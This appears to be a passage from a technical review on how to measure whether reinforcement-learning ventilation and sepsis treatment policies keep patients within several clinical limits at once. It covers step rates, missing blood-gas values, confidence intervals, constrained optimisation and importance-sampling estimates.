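In real data the step rate would also change, and whether it rose or fell would depend on how the researcher scores a step. Suppose a patient's airway pressure exceeds the limit for 20 minutes in three days. If the researcher scores each step by its worst value, the patient complies in 71 of 72 one-hour steps (98.6%) but only 17 of 18 four-hour steps (94.4%). If the researcher uses the average value instead, the breach may disappear from the four-hour record.

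In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) trained sepsis treatment policies on the same patients using time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Most earlier work used four-hour steps, which critics thought might hide rapid changes. The one-hour and two-hour policies gave the best overall results under one of the two training methods, but the pattern differed under the other. To compare the policies, Sun and Tang had to convert their actions so that all could be scored on the same time grid. Compliance rates also need a common grid to be comparable.

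### Patients with long stays

A step rate gives a patient who stays 20 days 20 times the weight of one who stays one day. Suppose 90 patients stay one day (12 two-hour steps) and meet every limit at 95% of steps, while ten sicker patients stay 20 days (240 steps) and meet every limit at 60%. The ten account for 69% of all steps, so the step rate is 71%, although the average of the patients' own rates is 91.5%.

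Hospital data can be almost this uneven. *Self-reported attitudes versus actual practice of oxygen therapy*, a study of three hospitals, collected 107,888 blood gas results from 5,565 admissions, an average of 19 per admission. The median patient had seven and the upper quartile was 19, so the quarter of patients with the most samples supplied at least 60% of the results.

Statisticians face the same choice in trials that randomise whole hospitals or schools, known as clusters. In the *CRT-Estimands Framework*, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify whether each person or each cluster has equal weight. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* describes cluster size as informative when outcomes or treatment effects depend on how many people a cluster contains. A patient's time steps are like the people in a cluster, and the ten long-stay patients are an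 example of informative size. The step rate measures the share of ventilator time within limits, and the average over patients describes a typical patient's experience.

The violation-free rate weights every patient equally, but a longer stay gives more chances for a violation. A patient who dies after six hours has only three steps and may well have no violations. Counting only each patient's first 72 hours removes part of the advantage of short stays, but the researcher still has to decide how to count patients who die or leave the ventilator before then.

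### Limits met at different moments

In this invented episode, each limit holds for most of the time, yet they never all hold together.

| Step | PaO2 | PaCO2 | PIP | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | met | met | missed |
| 2 | missed | met | met | missed |
| 3 | met | missed | met | missed |
| 4 | met | missed | met | missed |
| 5 | met | met | missed | missed |

Researchers should combine the limits at each time step before summarising over time. A researcher who first checks whether the patient met each of three limits "most of the time" might record a joint success for an episode in which the patient rarely met all three at once. A policy can produce such an episode by alternating between settings that correct one problem and cause another.

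Checking each limit across the whole episode gives the same violation-free rate as checking all limits together at each step, because either way an episode counts only if every limit holds at every step.

### Blood samples and values carried forward

A ventilator measures airway pressure continuously, but PaO2 and PaCO2 are known only when someone takes a blood sample. In *Self-reported attitudes versus actual practice of oxygen therapy*, the median gap between samples was 214 minutes, and at least three quarters of gaps were longer than two hours. The trial protocol *High-flow Oxygen and Nitric Oxide inhalation versus high-flow oxygen alone* describes four to six samples a day as standard for acute respiratory failure. That is 12 to 18 samples in 72 hours, so at least half of the 36 two-hour steps would have no new blood gas measurement.

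Researchers often fill such gaps by carrying the last value forward, as Yu and colleagues did in their training records. The invented record below shows how this can go wrong when the PaCO2 limit is 60 mmHg. Its last column assumes that PaCO2 changes linearly between samples.

| Time | True PaCO2 | Blood sample | Carried forward | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
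| 10:00 | 57 | none | 64 | 60 |
| 12:00 | 54 | none | 64 | 56 |
| 14:00 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 16:00 | 63 | none | 52 | 54 |
| 18:00 | 66 | none | 52 | 56 |
| 20:00 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

Carrying values forward extends the first violation by two steps and misses the second completely. The filled record correctly shows three of the seven steps over the limit, but it misclassifies four steps. Straight-line interpolation corrects the length of the first violation but still misses the second. Warfarin researchers routinely use this interpolation. *An observational study of international normalized ratio control according to NICE criteria* applied it only when two tests were no more than 84 days apart, because a longer gap probably meant that treatment had stopped.

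Combining old blood gases with current pressures can also produce a record of a state the patient was never in. Suppose a patient has a PaCO2 of 55 and a PIP of 37 at 08:00. The clinician lowers the pressure, and by 10:00 the PIP is 33 but the PaCO2 has risen to 63. If the researcher carries the old blood gas forward, the 10:00 record has a PaCO2 of 55 and a PIP of 33, which counts as compliant with both limits.

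One remedy is to let old values expire. Kondrup and colleagues carried some measurements forward only up to a time limit. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) instead lets an old value fade towards the average for all patients. This may help a model predict what happens next, but it is unsuitable for counting violations. If the average is 45, a PaCO2 of 70 would fade below 60 and be counted as a success without any new blood sample.

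Counting only the steps with a fresh sample avoids guesswork but changes which moments are included. Liang and colleagues found that hospitals measure sicker patients more often. The trial protocol *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)* requires hourly samples for unstable patients whose results directly change treatment, and samples every four hours or less often for stable ones. A rate per sample would therefore give more weight to unstable patients than a rate per hour would.

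Hospitals also differ in how often they sample blood gases. *Association between ICU-level variation in arterial blood gas utilization and in-hospital mortality* (Yawata, Uchino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average number of recorded samples in the first 24 hours ranged from about two to nearly six across 87 Japanese intensive care units. The registry stores at most six samples per patient and keeps the worst six when there are more. A compliance rate calculated from those records would make the care of the most closely monitored patients look worse than it was. Simulated patients have a blood gas value at every step, so their rates are not directly comparable with rates from hospital samples.

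### What was counted in the 98 digital twins

Yu and colleagues most likely counted twins rather than time steps for compliance and driving pressure, although the caption calls each rate a "proportion of times". All ten percentages they give for these two measures match whole numbers of twins. If each twin had 36 steps, a step rate could take 3,529 different values, only 99 of which match a whole number of twins. All ten percentages would be very unlikely to fall among those 99 by chance.

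This is still an inference, and it does not fit well with the statement that the figures are means over five runs. The mean of five whole numbers is usually not a whole number, but all ten means are, so the main figures may come from a single run.

Even if Yu and colleagues counted twins, it isn't clear whether a twin had to meet the limits at every step to pass, or only at the end. If 47 twins had no violation in 36 steps and the other 51 had one violating step each, the share of steps within the limits would be 98.6%. If the 51 were outside the limits throughout, it would be 48%.

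### How precise a count of 98 is

Another 98 twins from the same population would give a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's true rate. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ patients, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

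Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Position*, 2025) recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests of language models. In their simulations with 100 test questions, the usual textbook interval, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. Its failure is most obvious when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a policy kept all 98 twins within limits, the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 96% to 100%.

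| Policy | Twins within all limits | Rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-CQL | 47 of 98 | 48% | 38% to 58% |
| Clinicians | 43 of 98 | 44% | 34% to 54% |
| BCQ | 41 of 98 | 42% | 33% to 52% |
| DeepVent | 34 of 98 | 35% | 26% to 45% |
| DDQN | 22 of 98 | 22% | 15% to 32% |

These intervals are much wider than the published spreads. T-CQL's rate has a standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points over five runs, whereas the standard error from having only 98 twins is about 5.0 points. Repeating a test on the same 98 twins shows how much the result varies with chance events in training or simulation, but no number of repeats shows how the policy would do with other patients. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026), which tests a model on a fixed set of problems, reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately for this reason.

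A study can also combine them. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a paper on detecting faked videos, adds the variance from sampling participants to the variance between training runs divided by the number of runs. For T-CQL, with five runs, that gives

$$\sqrt{5.05^2+\frac{1.15^2}{5}}\approx5.07$$

The runs add almost nothing to the uncertainty, so more twins would improve the estimate but more runs would barely help. Neither figure accounts for errors in the simulator.

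### Comparing two policies on the same twins

The intervals for T-CQL and the clinicians' policy overlap widely, but that does not settle whether one is better. Both policies treated the same 98 twins, so a fair comparison looks at each twin under both. Twins in which both policies succeeded or both failed do not favour either one. McNemar's test uses only the others. Let $b$ be the number of twins in which only the first policy succeeded and $c$ the number in which only the second did. If the policies are equally good, each of these $b+c$ twins is equally likely to favour either policy, like a coin toss. When $b>c$, the exact two-sided P value is

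$$P=2\sum_{x=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{x}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

The medical AI review *TRIAGE* describes the same test for comparing two classifiers on one set of cases.

Yu and colleagues don't report $b$ and $c$, but T-CQL succeeded in four more twins than the clinicians' policy, so $b-c=4$. The P value is lowest if T-CQL succeeded in all 43 twins in which the clinicians' policy did, plus four others. Then $b=4$ and $c=0$, and P is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. If T-CQL instead gained 14 twins and lost ten, P would be 0.54. Since every possible pairing gives a P value of at least 0.125, the four-twin lead isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level.

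The same reasoning gives a range of exact P values for other pairs of policies.

| Comparison | Twins within limits | Lowest possible P | Highest possible P |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-CQL and clinicians | 47 and 43 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| T-CQL and BCQ | 47 and 41 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| T-CQL and DeepVent | 47 and 34 | 0.0002 | 0.18 |
| Clinicians and DDQN | 43 and 22 | below 0.000001 | 0.013 |

DDQN kept 21 fewer twins within limits than the clinicians' policy did, and this difference is significant however the two policies' results are paired. T-CQL's lead over BCQ is significant only if BCQ never succeeded in a twin where T-CQL failed. T-CQL's lead over DeepVent is significant if DeepVent succeeded in at most 12 twins where T-CQL failed. A list of which twins each policy kept within limits would replace these ranges with single values.

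With so few informative twins, the version of the test matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too cautious and recommended a "mid-P" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact P value. For a split of four to none, this gives 0.0625, still above 0.05. The large-sample version gives 0.046, but its approximation is doubtful for four twins, and the P value would exceed 0.05 if there were even one twin that the clinicians' policy kept within limits and T-CQL did not.

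A non-significant result doesn't show that the policies are equally good. Yu and colleagues generated the twins by computer, so they could test the lead on a larger sample. With 980 twins and the same rates, T-CQL would lead by about 40 twins, which would be significant if the policies' results differed for fewer than about 400 twins.

### When to resample whole patients

Wilson intervals and McNemar's test suit studies with one yes-or-no result per patient. A step rate uses many results per patient, and results from the same patient tend to be similar. If each of the 98 twins had 36 steps and 48% of all steps were compliant, treating the 3,528 steps as independent would give an interval of about ±1.7 percentage points. But if each twin were compliant at every step or at none, the study would have only 98 independent results, and the interval would be about ±10 points. The analyses of BRAVE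 by breath and by time differed partly for this reason.

Resampling whole patients, a form of the bootstrap, accounts for the resemblance without requiring a model of it. The researcher draws 98 twins at random from the original 98, allowing repeats, and keeps all the steps of each twin drawn. The researcher then calculates the step rate in this new sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the rates form the interval. *Not All Is Lost* (2026) does this with users of a recommendation system, drawing 10,000 samples and keeping all the observations of each user drawn.

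To compare two policies, the researcher keeps both policies' results for each twin together and calculates the difference between their rates in every new sample. This preserves the pairing that McNemar's test uses, and it also works for averages over patients and for stays of unequal length.

Resampling is less reliable when there are few patients, even if each one has many steps. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they tested on clustered results, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster kept the right coverage at every sample size. In a bedside study of 20 patients, such a model would give each patient a separate compliance rate and estimate how much those rates vary.

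## Why average reward and average cost do not measure joint compliance

Developers usually train a treatment policy to earn a high average reward, sometimes while keeping an average cost low. Both averages add up violations of the clinical limits over time, but the joint compliance rate depends on how many of those violations happen at the same time. A policy can therefore have a better average than another policy but a lower joint compliance rate.

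### A reward for each measurement in range

At every step, Yousuf and colleagues reward IntelliLung for keeping seven measurements within their safe ranges. Each measurement has a weight $w_i$, and the range reward is the weighted share in range:

$$r_{\text{range}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{7}w_i\,m_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{7}w_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if measurement $i$ is in range and 0 otherwise. Blood pH, PaCO2, PaO2 and the two oxygen saturations each have a weight of 2, and mean arterial pressure and heart rate each have a weight of 1, so the weights sum to 12.

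Suppose one policy always misses the PaCO2 range and keeps the other six measurements in range. This could happen in patients with long-standing high carbon dioxide, whose raised bicarbonate keeps their pH normal. The policy earns 10/12, or 0.83, at every step, but its joint compliance rate is 0%. A second policy keeps everything in range half the time and misses all three oxygen ranges the other half. It earns 1 when everything is in range and 6/12 otherwise, for an average of 0.75, and its joint compliance rate is 50%. The range reward therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though its joint compliance rate is lower.

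The reward counts low or high oxygen three times, which is part of the problem. PaO2 and the two saturations describe much the same thing and tend to leave their ranges together, so a single oxygen problem can remove half the reward. If the three shared one weight of 2, the total would be 8 and the second policy would rank above the first.

| Policy | Range reward | Range reward with oxygen counted once | Joint compliance rate |
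|---|---|---|---|
| Always misses PaCO2 only | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Misses all three oxygen measurements half the time | 0.75 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Always misses heart rate only | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |

Even if oxygen were counted only once, the policy that always misses the heart rate limit would tie with the one that meets every limit half the time.

With the actual weights, a step outside at least one range loses between 1/12 of the reward and all of it. An average range reward of $R$ therefore confines the joint rate $J$ to

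$$\max\big(0,\;1-12(1-R)\big)\;\le\;J\;\le\;R$$

With a range reward of 0.95, the joint rate could be anywhere from 40% to 95%. Only a range reward of at least 0.992 would guarantee a joint rate of at least 90%.

IntelliLung's full reward has two more terms. The first is a penalty of 1 for every step on the ventilator, which stops the policy from prolonging ventilation to collect more range rewards. Since the range reward is at most 1, adding it to this penalty gives the negative of the weighted share of measurements out of range. The range reward therefore also works as an average cost.

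The other term rewards ventilator-free days, the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator, usually within the first 28 or 30. Yousuf and colleagues chose this outcome over mortality because mortality also depends on the underlying disease and is a weaker measure of the quality of ventilation. They add a share of this reward at each step, with an adjustable weight to balance it against the range reward. A policy that gets patients off the ventilator sooner can therefore earn a higher total even if it violates more limits.

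### Average cost as a constraint

Instead of mixing harm into the reward, a developer can measure it separately and set a ceiling on it. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d$ to the usual states, actions and rewards. The policy $\pi$ should solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

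$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes the policy would produce, and $\gamma_c$ discounts later costs. The second half of the formula is an expected-cost constraint.

Wachi and colleagues explain that this formulation is popular because costs add up over time in the same way as rewards. An algorithm can subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and then train as if there were no constraint. After each batch of episodes it updates the multiplier $\lambda$ from the batch's average cost $\bar c$, measured on the same scale as the budget:

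$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\bar c-d)\big)$$

Lagrangian methods raise $\lambda$ when the average cost is over budget, which increases the penalty for violations. They lower $\lambda$ when the average cost is under budget, which gives reward more relative weight in training.

How well the average cost measures joint compliance depends on how $c$ is defined. If $c$ is 1 whenever at least one limit fails, the undiscounted average cost per step equals one minus the joint compliance rate. If $c$ counts the failed limits, the average is the sum of the miss rates for the separate limits, which only narrows the joint rate to a range. If $c$ grows with the size of each breach, slight breaches at every step can produce the same average as a few severe ones, so the average may not usefully bound the joint rate.

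Discounting further weakens the connection between average cost and joint compliance. With $\gamma_c=0.99$ and 36 two-hour steps, a violation at the last step adds about 70% as much to the cost as one at the first. Two policies with the same number of violations can therefore have different costs if their violations occur at different times.

Even a cost of 1 for any missed limit gives only the step rate, not the violation-free rate.

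### Two meanings of "joint"

A joint chance constraint requires several conditions to hold together with at least a stated probability. Researchers use the word "joint" both for several limits at one moment and for one limit at many moments. With $m_{tj}=1$ if limit $j$ holds at step $t$, the two versions are

$$\Pr\big(m_{t1}=m_{t2}=\dots=m_{tk}=1\big)\ge1-\varepsilon\qquad\text{(all limits at step }t)$$

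$$\Pr\big(m_{1j}=m_{2j}=\dots=m_{Tj}=1\big)\ge1-\varepsilon\qquad\text{(limit }j\text{ at all steps)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted probability of failure. Meeting one version doesn't guarantee the other. If every patient has one short carbon dioxide breach at a different time, most patients are within all limits at any given step, but nobody keeps the carbon dioxide limit throughout. Conversely, a policy that always controls carbon dioxide but always leaves oxygen too low satisfies the second version for carbon dioxide and never satisfies the first.

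In control theory, "joint" usually refers to time. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* contrasts a joint constraint, which covers the system's whole path, with an individual constraint, which covers only the next state. Either constraint can include several limits if a state counts as safe only when all of them hold. A joint constraint defined this way sets a minimum violation-free rate under all the limits, which is stricter than either formula above.

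### Splitting a joint constraint into single ones

Joint chance constraints are hard to optimise directly because the safety of an episode is not a sum over its steps. A common workaround uses Boole's inequality to divide the permitted failure probability, this time among limits and steps together. With three limits, 36 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 10%, an equal split allows each of the 108 conditions to fail with probability at most 0.093%.

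Satisfying the split constraint guarantees the joint one, but the split constraint is conservative because it counts every miss in a bad episode separately. Suppose 5% of patients spend 12 hours, or six time steps, with both carbon dioxide and pressure out of range, and the other 95% have no violations. The policy meets a joint target of 90%. But each affected patient has 12 misses, so the average is 0.6 misses per patient, and the split constraint allows only 0.1. To satisfy it, the policy would have to reduce the affected share to 0.83%, perhaps by withholding a treatment that helps other patients.

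Engineers can make the method less conservative by giving a larger share of the permitted risk to the conditions that are hardest to meet. The policy in the example would still fail, because the shares must add up to 0.1.

In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) use Boole's inequality to bound the probability that a patient breaches a limit between clinical decisions. Their policy chooses both the treatment and how long to wait before reassessing the patient. At each reassessment, the patient must be far enough inside the limit to allow for the change expected before the next one. The proof considers two possible failures in each interval: the patient may start too close to the limit, or an unexpected disturbance may exceed the allowance. With eight intervals and a total permitted failure probability of 10%, each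 of the 16 possible failures is permitted a probability of 0.625%.

Recent control research avoids the split by adding memory to the state. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control* does this with two yes-or-no variables. Let $z_t$ be 1 as long as no violation has occurred up to step $t$, and 0 from the first violation onwards, starting with $z_0=1$. Then $v_t=z_{t-1}-z_t$ is 1 only at the step of the first violation. Adding $v_t$ over an episode gives 1 if there was any violation and 0 if there was none, so

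$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t\Big]=\Pr(\text{at least one violation})\le\varepsilon$$

The left side is an expected cost, so Lagrangian methods apply, and it now equals the joint failure probability. In the example where 5% of patients are affected, it would be 0.05 instead of 0.6.

This formulation penalizes only the first violation. Once a patient has crossed a limit, any incentive for the policy to bring the patient back has to come from the reward. This matters in intensive care, where a two-hour breach is very different from a two-day one.

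Even under an exact joint constraint, the policy with the lowest average cost can include actions that are certain to cause a violation. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The first has a cost of 0 and always leads to a violation. The second has a cost of 1 and keeps the system safe half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the policy with the lowest average cost picks each action half the time, so a violation is certain in half of all episodes.

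Their remedy is to minimise the cost of the safe episodes only. In simulations of a delivery robot with a required success rate of 60%, this reduced the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7. This makes sense when a violation is final, as in a plane crash, because how much fuel the flight saved no longer matters. It suits ventilation less well, because a patient whose PaCO2 has been too high for two hours still needs good treatment afterwards, so the objective should still include the rest of that episode.

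### What medical studies measure

#### One limit over time

Wang and colleagues tested their continuous-time method on a simulated sepsis patient. The only safety limit was a blood lactate of 8.5 mmol/L, since high lactate is a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. They also measured the SOFA score, which grades the failure of several organs and is higher in sicker patients. The table gives results for four of their eight methods, each averaged over 500 runs. The last column is the safety rate after the first 20 hours.

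| Method | Mean SOFA score | Mean lactate (mmol/L) | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO (constrained), flexible timing | 7.85 | 6.23 | 100% |
| SAC (unconstrained), flexible timing | 8.92 | 6.60 | 25.8% |
| PCPO (constrained), fixed timing | 8.06 | 7.85 | 4.6% |
| CPO (constrained), fixed timing | 8.15 | 8.53 | 0.6% |

With PCPO and fixed timing, mean lactate was below the limit but the safety rate was under 5%. The two CPO policies differed by more than 99 percentage points in safety rate but by only 0.3 points in mean SOFA score, a gap that Wang and colleagues describe as modest.

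These safety rates measure how often a single limit held at every time step, so they can't show how often several limits held together. The limit is also permissive, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because lactate above 4 mmol/L is already associated with significantly higher mortality. Even the policy with a perfect safety rate had a mean lactate well above 4 mmol/L.

#### Guideline rules in sepsis treatment

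Liang and colleagues trained sepsis treatment policies on hospital records, with a constraint on expected cost. The cost is 1 when an action breaks a rule based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, and the limit is an average of 0.10 per step. One rule forbids high doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) before the patient has had enough fluid. They trained some policies on structured data alone, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and others on a fuller record that included clinical notes and patterns in what staff recorded.

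| Policy | FQE score | Guideline violations |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.528 | 7.9% |
| Structured data, unconstrained | 0.591 | 18.2% |
| Structured data, constrained | 0.582 | 7.8% |
| Fuller record, unconstrained | 0.679 | 13.1% |
| Fuller record, constrained | 0.662 | 5.3% |

Without the constraint, the policy trained on structured data had a higher expected reward than the clinicians but broke the rules more than twice as often. Adding the constraint reduced its violations to the clinicians' level and lowered its FQE score by only 0.009.

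A joint rate can be recovered here, at least for the rules. An action incurs the same cost whether it breaks one rule or several, so if the percentages count steps, the constrained policy with structured data followed every rule at 92.2% of steps, and the clinicians did at 92.1%. But the rules cover the treatment given, not the patient's response, so a step could comply with all of them while the patient's blood pressure or oxygen was dangerously low. Liang and colleagues also give only examples of the rules, so another team couldn't reproduce the rate from the paper.

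The share of patients treated without any violation remains almost unknown. With 18 four-hour steps per patient, a violation rate of 7.8% means an average of 1.4 violations per patient. Depending on how the violations were spread across patients, anywhere from none to 92% of patients could have been treated without one. For the constrained policy with the fuller record, the range is 5% to 95%.

#### Lactate and blood pressure in MedGym

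Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built *MedGym*, a benchmark of simulated patients for testing treatment policies, from intensive-care data. In its sepsis version, the safety cost counts how many of three criteria fail at a decision point. The criteria are a cap on the vasopressor dose, a lactate below 4.0 mmol/L and an oxygen saturation above 88%. The constrained methods train with a budget of 0.1 failures per decision point.

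A policy that meets this budget satisfies all three criteria at 90% or more of decision points. If its average cost is exactly 0.1, the joint rate is between 90%, if the criteria always fail one at a time, and 96.7%, if all three always fail together. But each simulated run has 20 decision points, so the budget allows an average of two failures per run, and every run could include at least one.

The main safety result, SafeTime, is the share of time that lactate alone stays below 4.0. It was 89.2% in 70 test patients for a policy trained on the whole patient population with fixed decision times. The joint rate for the three criteria therefore can't have been higher than 89.2%, but the lactate figure doesn't set a minimum for it. The joint rate was lower if low saturation or excessive vasopressor doses occurred while lactate was acceptable.

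MedGym's second version simulates acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure). Its cost is the sum of four graded penalties, for high blood pressure, high lactate, low urine output and low PaO2, and the average cost must not exceed a budget of 0.8. The lactate penalty starts at 2.0 mmol/L and rises by 0.5 for each additional 1 mmol/L, up to a ceiling. If a patient's lactate stayed at 3.6 mmol/L and nothing else was penalized, the average cost would be exactly 0.8. The policy treating that patient would meet its budget with a joint compliance rate of 0%, because lactate would never be within its limit.

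SafeTime in this version is the share of time that mean arterial pressure is at least 65 mmHg. The reward accounts for low blood pressure, and none of the four penalties covers it, so the joint rate for the four safety criteria can't be calculated from SafeTime.

The same results show that policies with similar average measurements can differ widely in how often they keep within a limit. Wang and colleagues tested two constrained policies with flexible timing in ten patients, one trained on a simulation of the individual patient and the other on a group of similar patients. Mean arterial pressure averaged 72.9 mmHg under the first policy and 73.3 under the second, both inside the target zone of 65 to 80. But the first kept pressure at 65 or above 96% of the time, and the second only 62%. Average pressures varied far more between patients under the second policy, so high values in some patients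 offset low values in others.

### What averages do better

Averages are easier to optimise than joint rates partly because they rise with partial progress. If a policy brings all three of IntelliLung's oxygen measurements back into range while PaCO2 stays out, the range reward rises from 0.33 to 0.83, but the joint compliance rate stays at 0%. An algorithm trained only on the joint rate would get no reward for this improvement, and could have trouble improving at first when nearly every attempt misses some limit.

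A graded cost can also distinguish a small breach from a dangerous one. Suppose the upper limit for PaCO2 is 60 mmHg. Policy A leaves PaCO2 at 62 mmHg for 10% of the time, policy B leaves it at 100 mmHg for 5% of the time, and neither has any other violations. B has the higher joint compliance rate, at 95% compared with 90% for A. But the average excess is 0.2 mmHg for A and 2 mmHg for B, so A scores better on a cost based on the excess. Most clinicians would probably prefer A too.

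This advantage depends on sensible penalties. In MedGym's hypotension version, a life-threatening PaO2 of 30 mmHg receives the same penalty, 0.5, as a lactate of 3.0. A policy could offset very low oxygen in a few patients with slightly lower lactate in many. A joint rate doesn't require weighting harms against each other because it counts every breach equally, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish policy A's mild breaches from policy B's severe ones.

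Developers can train on an average and still measure joint compliance from numbers the training program already calculates. IntelliLung's range reward equals 1 only when all seven measurements are in range, so the joint compliance rate for those seven limits is the share of steps with a range reward of exactly 1. In MedGym, the joint compliance rate is the share of decision points with a safety cost of exactly 0.

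## Estimating joint compliance from hospital records and simulated patients

A new policy's joint compliance rate depends on how patients would respond to settings that, in most cases, they never received. If a clinician chose a PEEP of 8 and the policy would have chosen 12, the record doesn't show what the patient's PaO2 would have been at 12. Researchers can estimate the missing response from similar patients who received that setting, or calculate it in a simulator. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. Forty-five used only historical records, two used a simulated environment, and three tested the policy prospectively in people.

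### Reweighting recorded patients

Importance sampling keeps the recorded outcomes but changes how much each patient counts. Patients count for more if their clinicians did what the policy would have done. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(a\mid s)$ the probability that clinicians do. For patient $i$, multiply the ratios over all $T_i$ steps and divide by the total for all patients:

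$$\rho_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\mu(a_{it}\mid s_{it})},\qquad w_i=\frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j\rho_j}$$

Ventilator studies usually multiply these weights by a reward for survival. To estimate joint compliance, a researcher can replace that reward with an indicator $C_i$, which is 1 if patient $i$ stayed within every limit at every step and 0 otherwise. The sum $\sum_i w_iC_i$ then estimates the policy's joint compliance rate.

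Here is an invented example with five patients, two decisions each and two limits.

| Patient | Ratio at step 1 | Ratio at step 2 | Product | Weight | Oxygen limit | Carbon dioxide limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% | met | missed | missed |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 25% | missed | met | missed |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | met | met | met |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.25% | met | met | met |
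| E | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.25% | met | met | met |

Three of the five patients (60%) kept within both limits under their clinicians' treatment. The estimate for the policy is only 25%, because the policy favours the choices clinicians made for patients A and B.

An older form of the method divides by the number of patients instead of by the sum of the products, as the weighted form does. The older form is unbiased, but it can give rates above 100%. If all five patients had met both limits, it would give 8/5, or 160%. Volkers, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, uses the weighted form because its estimates usually vary less. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) also uses the weighted form.

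For a step rate, the weight at each step includes only the ratios up to that step, because later choices can't affect earlier compliance. Estimates for the first hours therefore vary less than estimates for the third day.

Nobody knows the clinicians' true probabilities, so researchers model them. Volkers trained models on data from 7,281 patients in MIMIC-IV to predict which of five ranges of driving pressure clinicians would choose every eight hours. The models were right about 30% of the time when they weren't given the clinician's previous choice and about 60% when they were, since clinicians left the range unchanged at 53% of decisions. Errors in these probabilities multiply across decisions. If a model estimates a probability of 0.5 for choices whose true probability is 0.6, each ratio is 1.2 times too large, and the product for a week of 21 decisions is 46 times too large.

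### How many patients the estimate rests on

The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients treated under the policy who would give as much information as the weighted records. A common approximation is

$$\text{ESS}\approx\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the five patients above, this is 1/(0.5² + 0.25² + 0.125² + 2 × 0.0625²), or about 3. Equal weights would give 5, and putting all the weight on one patient would give 1.

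In one of Volkers' evaluations, two of the 1,457 test patients accounted for 71% of the weight in a policy's high estimated value. Their weights were 0.46 and 0.25, so the effective sample size was at most 1/(0.46² + 0.25²), or 3.6. If the outcome were joint compliance, a single breach in the patient with the larger weight would lower the estimated rate by 46 percentage points.

The weights become this uneven when the policy and the clinicians disagree. In Volkers' example, they agreed on the best action in only 17% of states. If a policy picks a single action in each state, every patient whose clinician departed from it even once gets zero weight. If clinicians had an independent 90% chance of matching such a policy at each step, only 2.3% of 36-step episodes would count. The usable sample can be small even when episodes are short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*,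 studied drug treatment after stroke with only two decisions per patient, and the effective sample size was 0.21% of the full sample. In that study, the most common treatment was 35 times as common as the rarest.

Researchers can limit extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) caps the ratios and repeats the analysis without the cap. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* mixes a small uniform probability into the model of clinicians' choices, which keeps the ratios' denominator away from zero. Volkers instead trained policies to stay closer to clinicians' choices, which raised the effective sample size. With these more reliable estimates, none of the policies consistently outperformed the clinicians.

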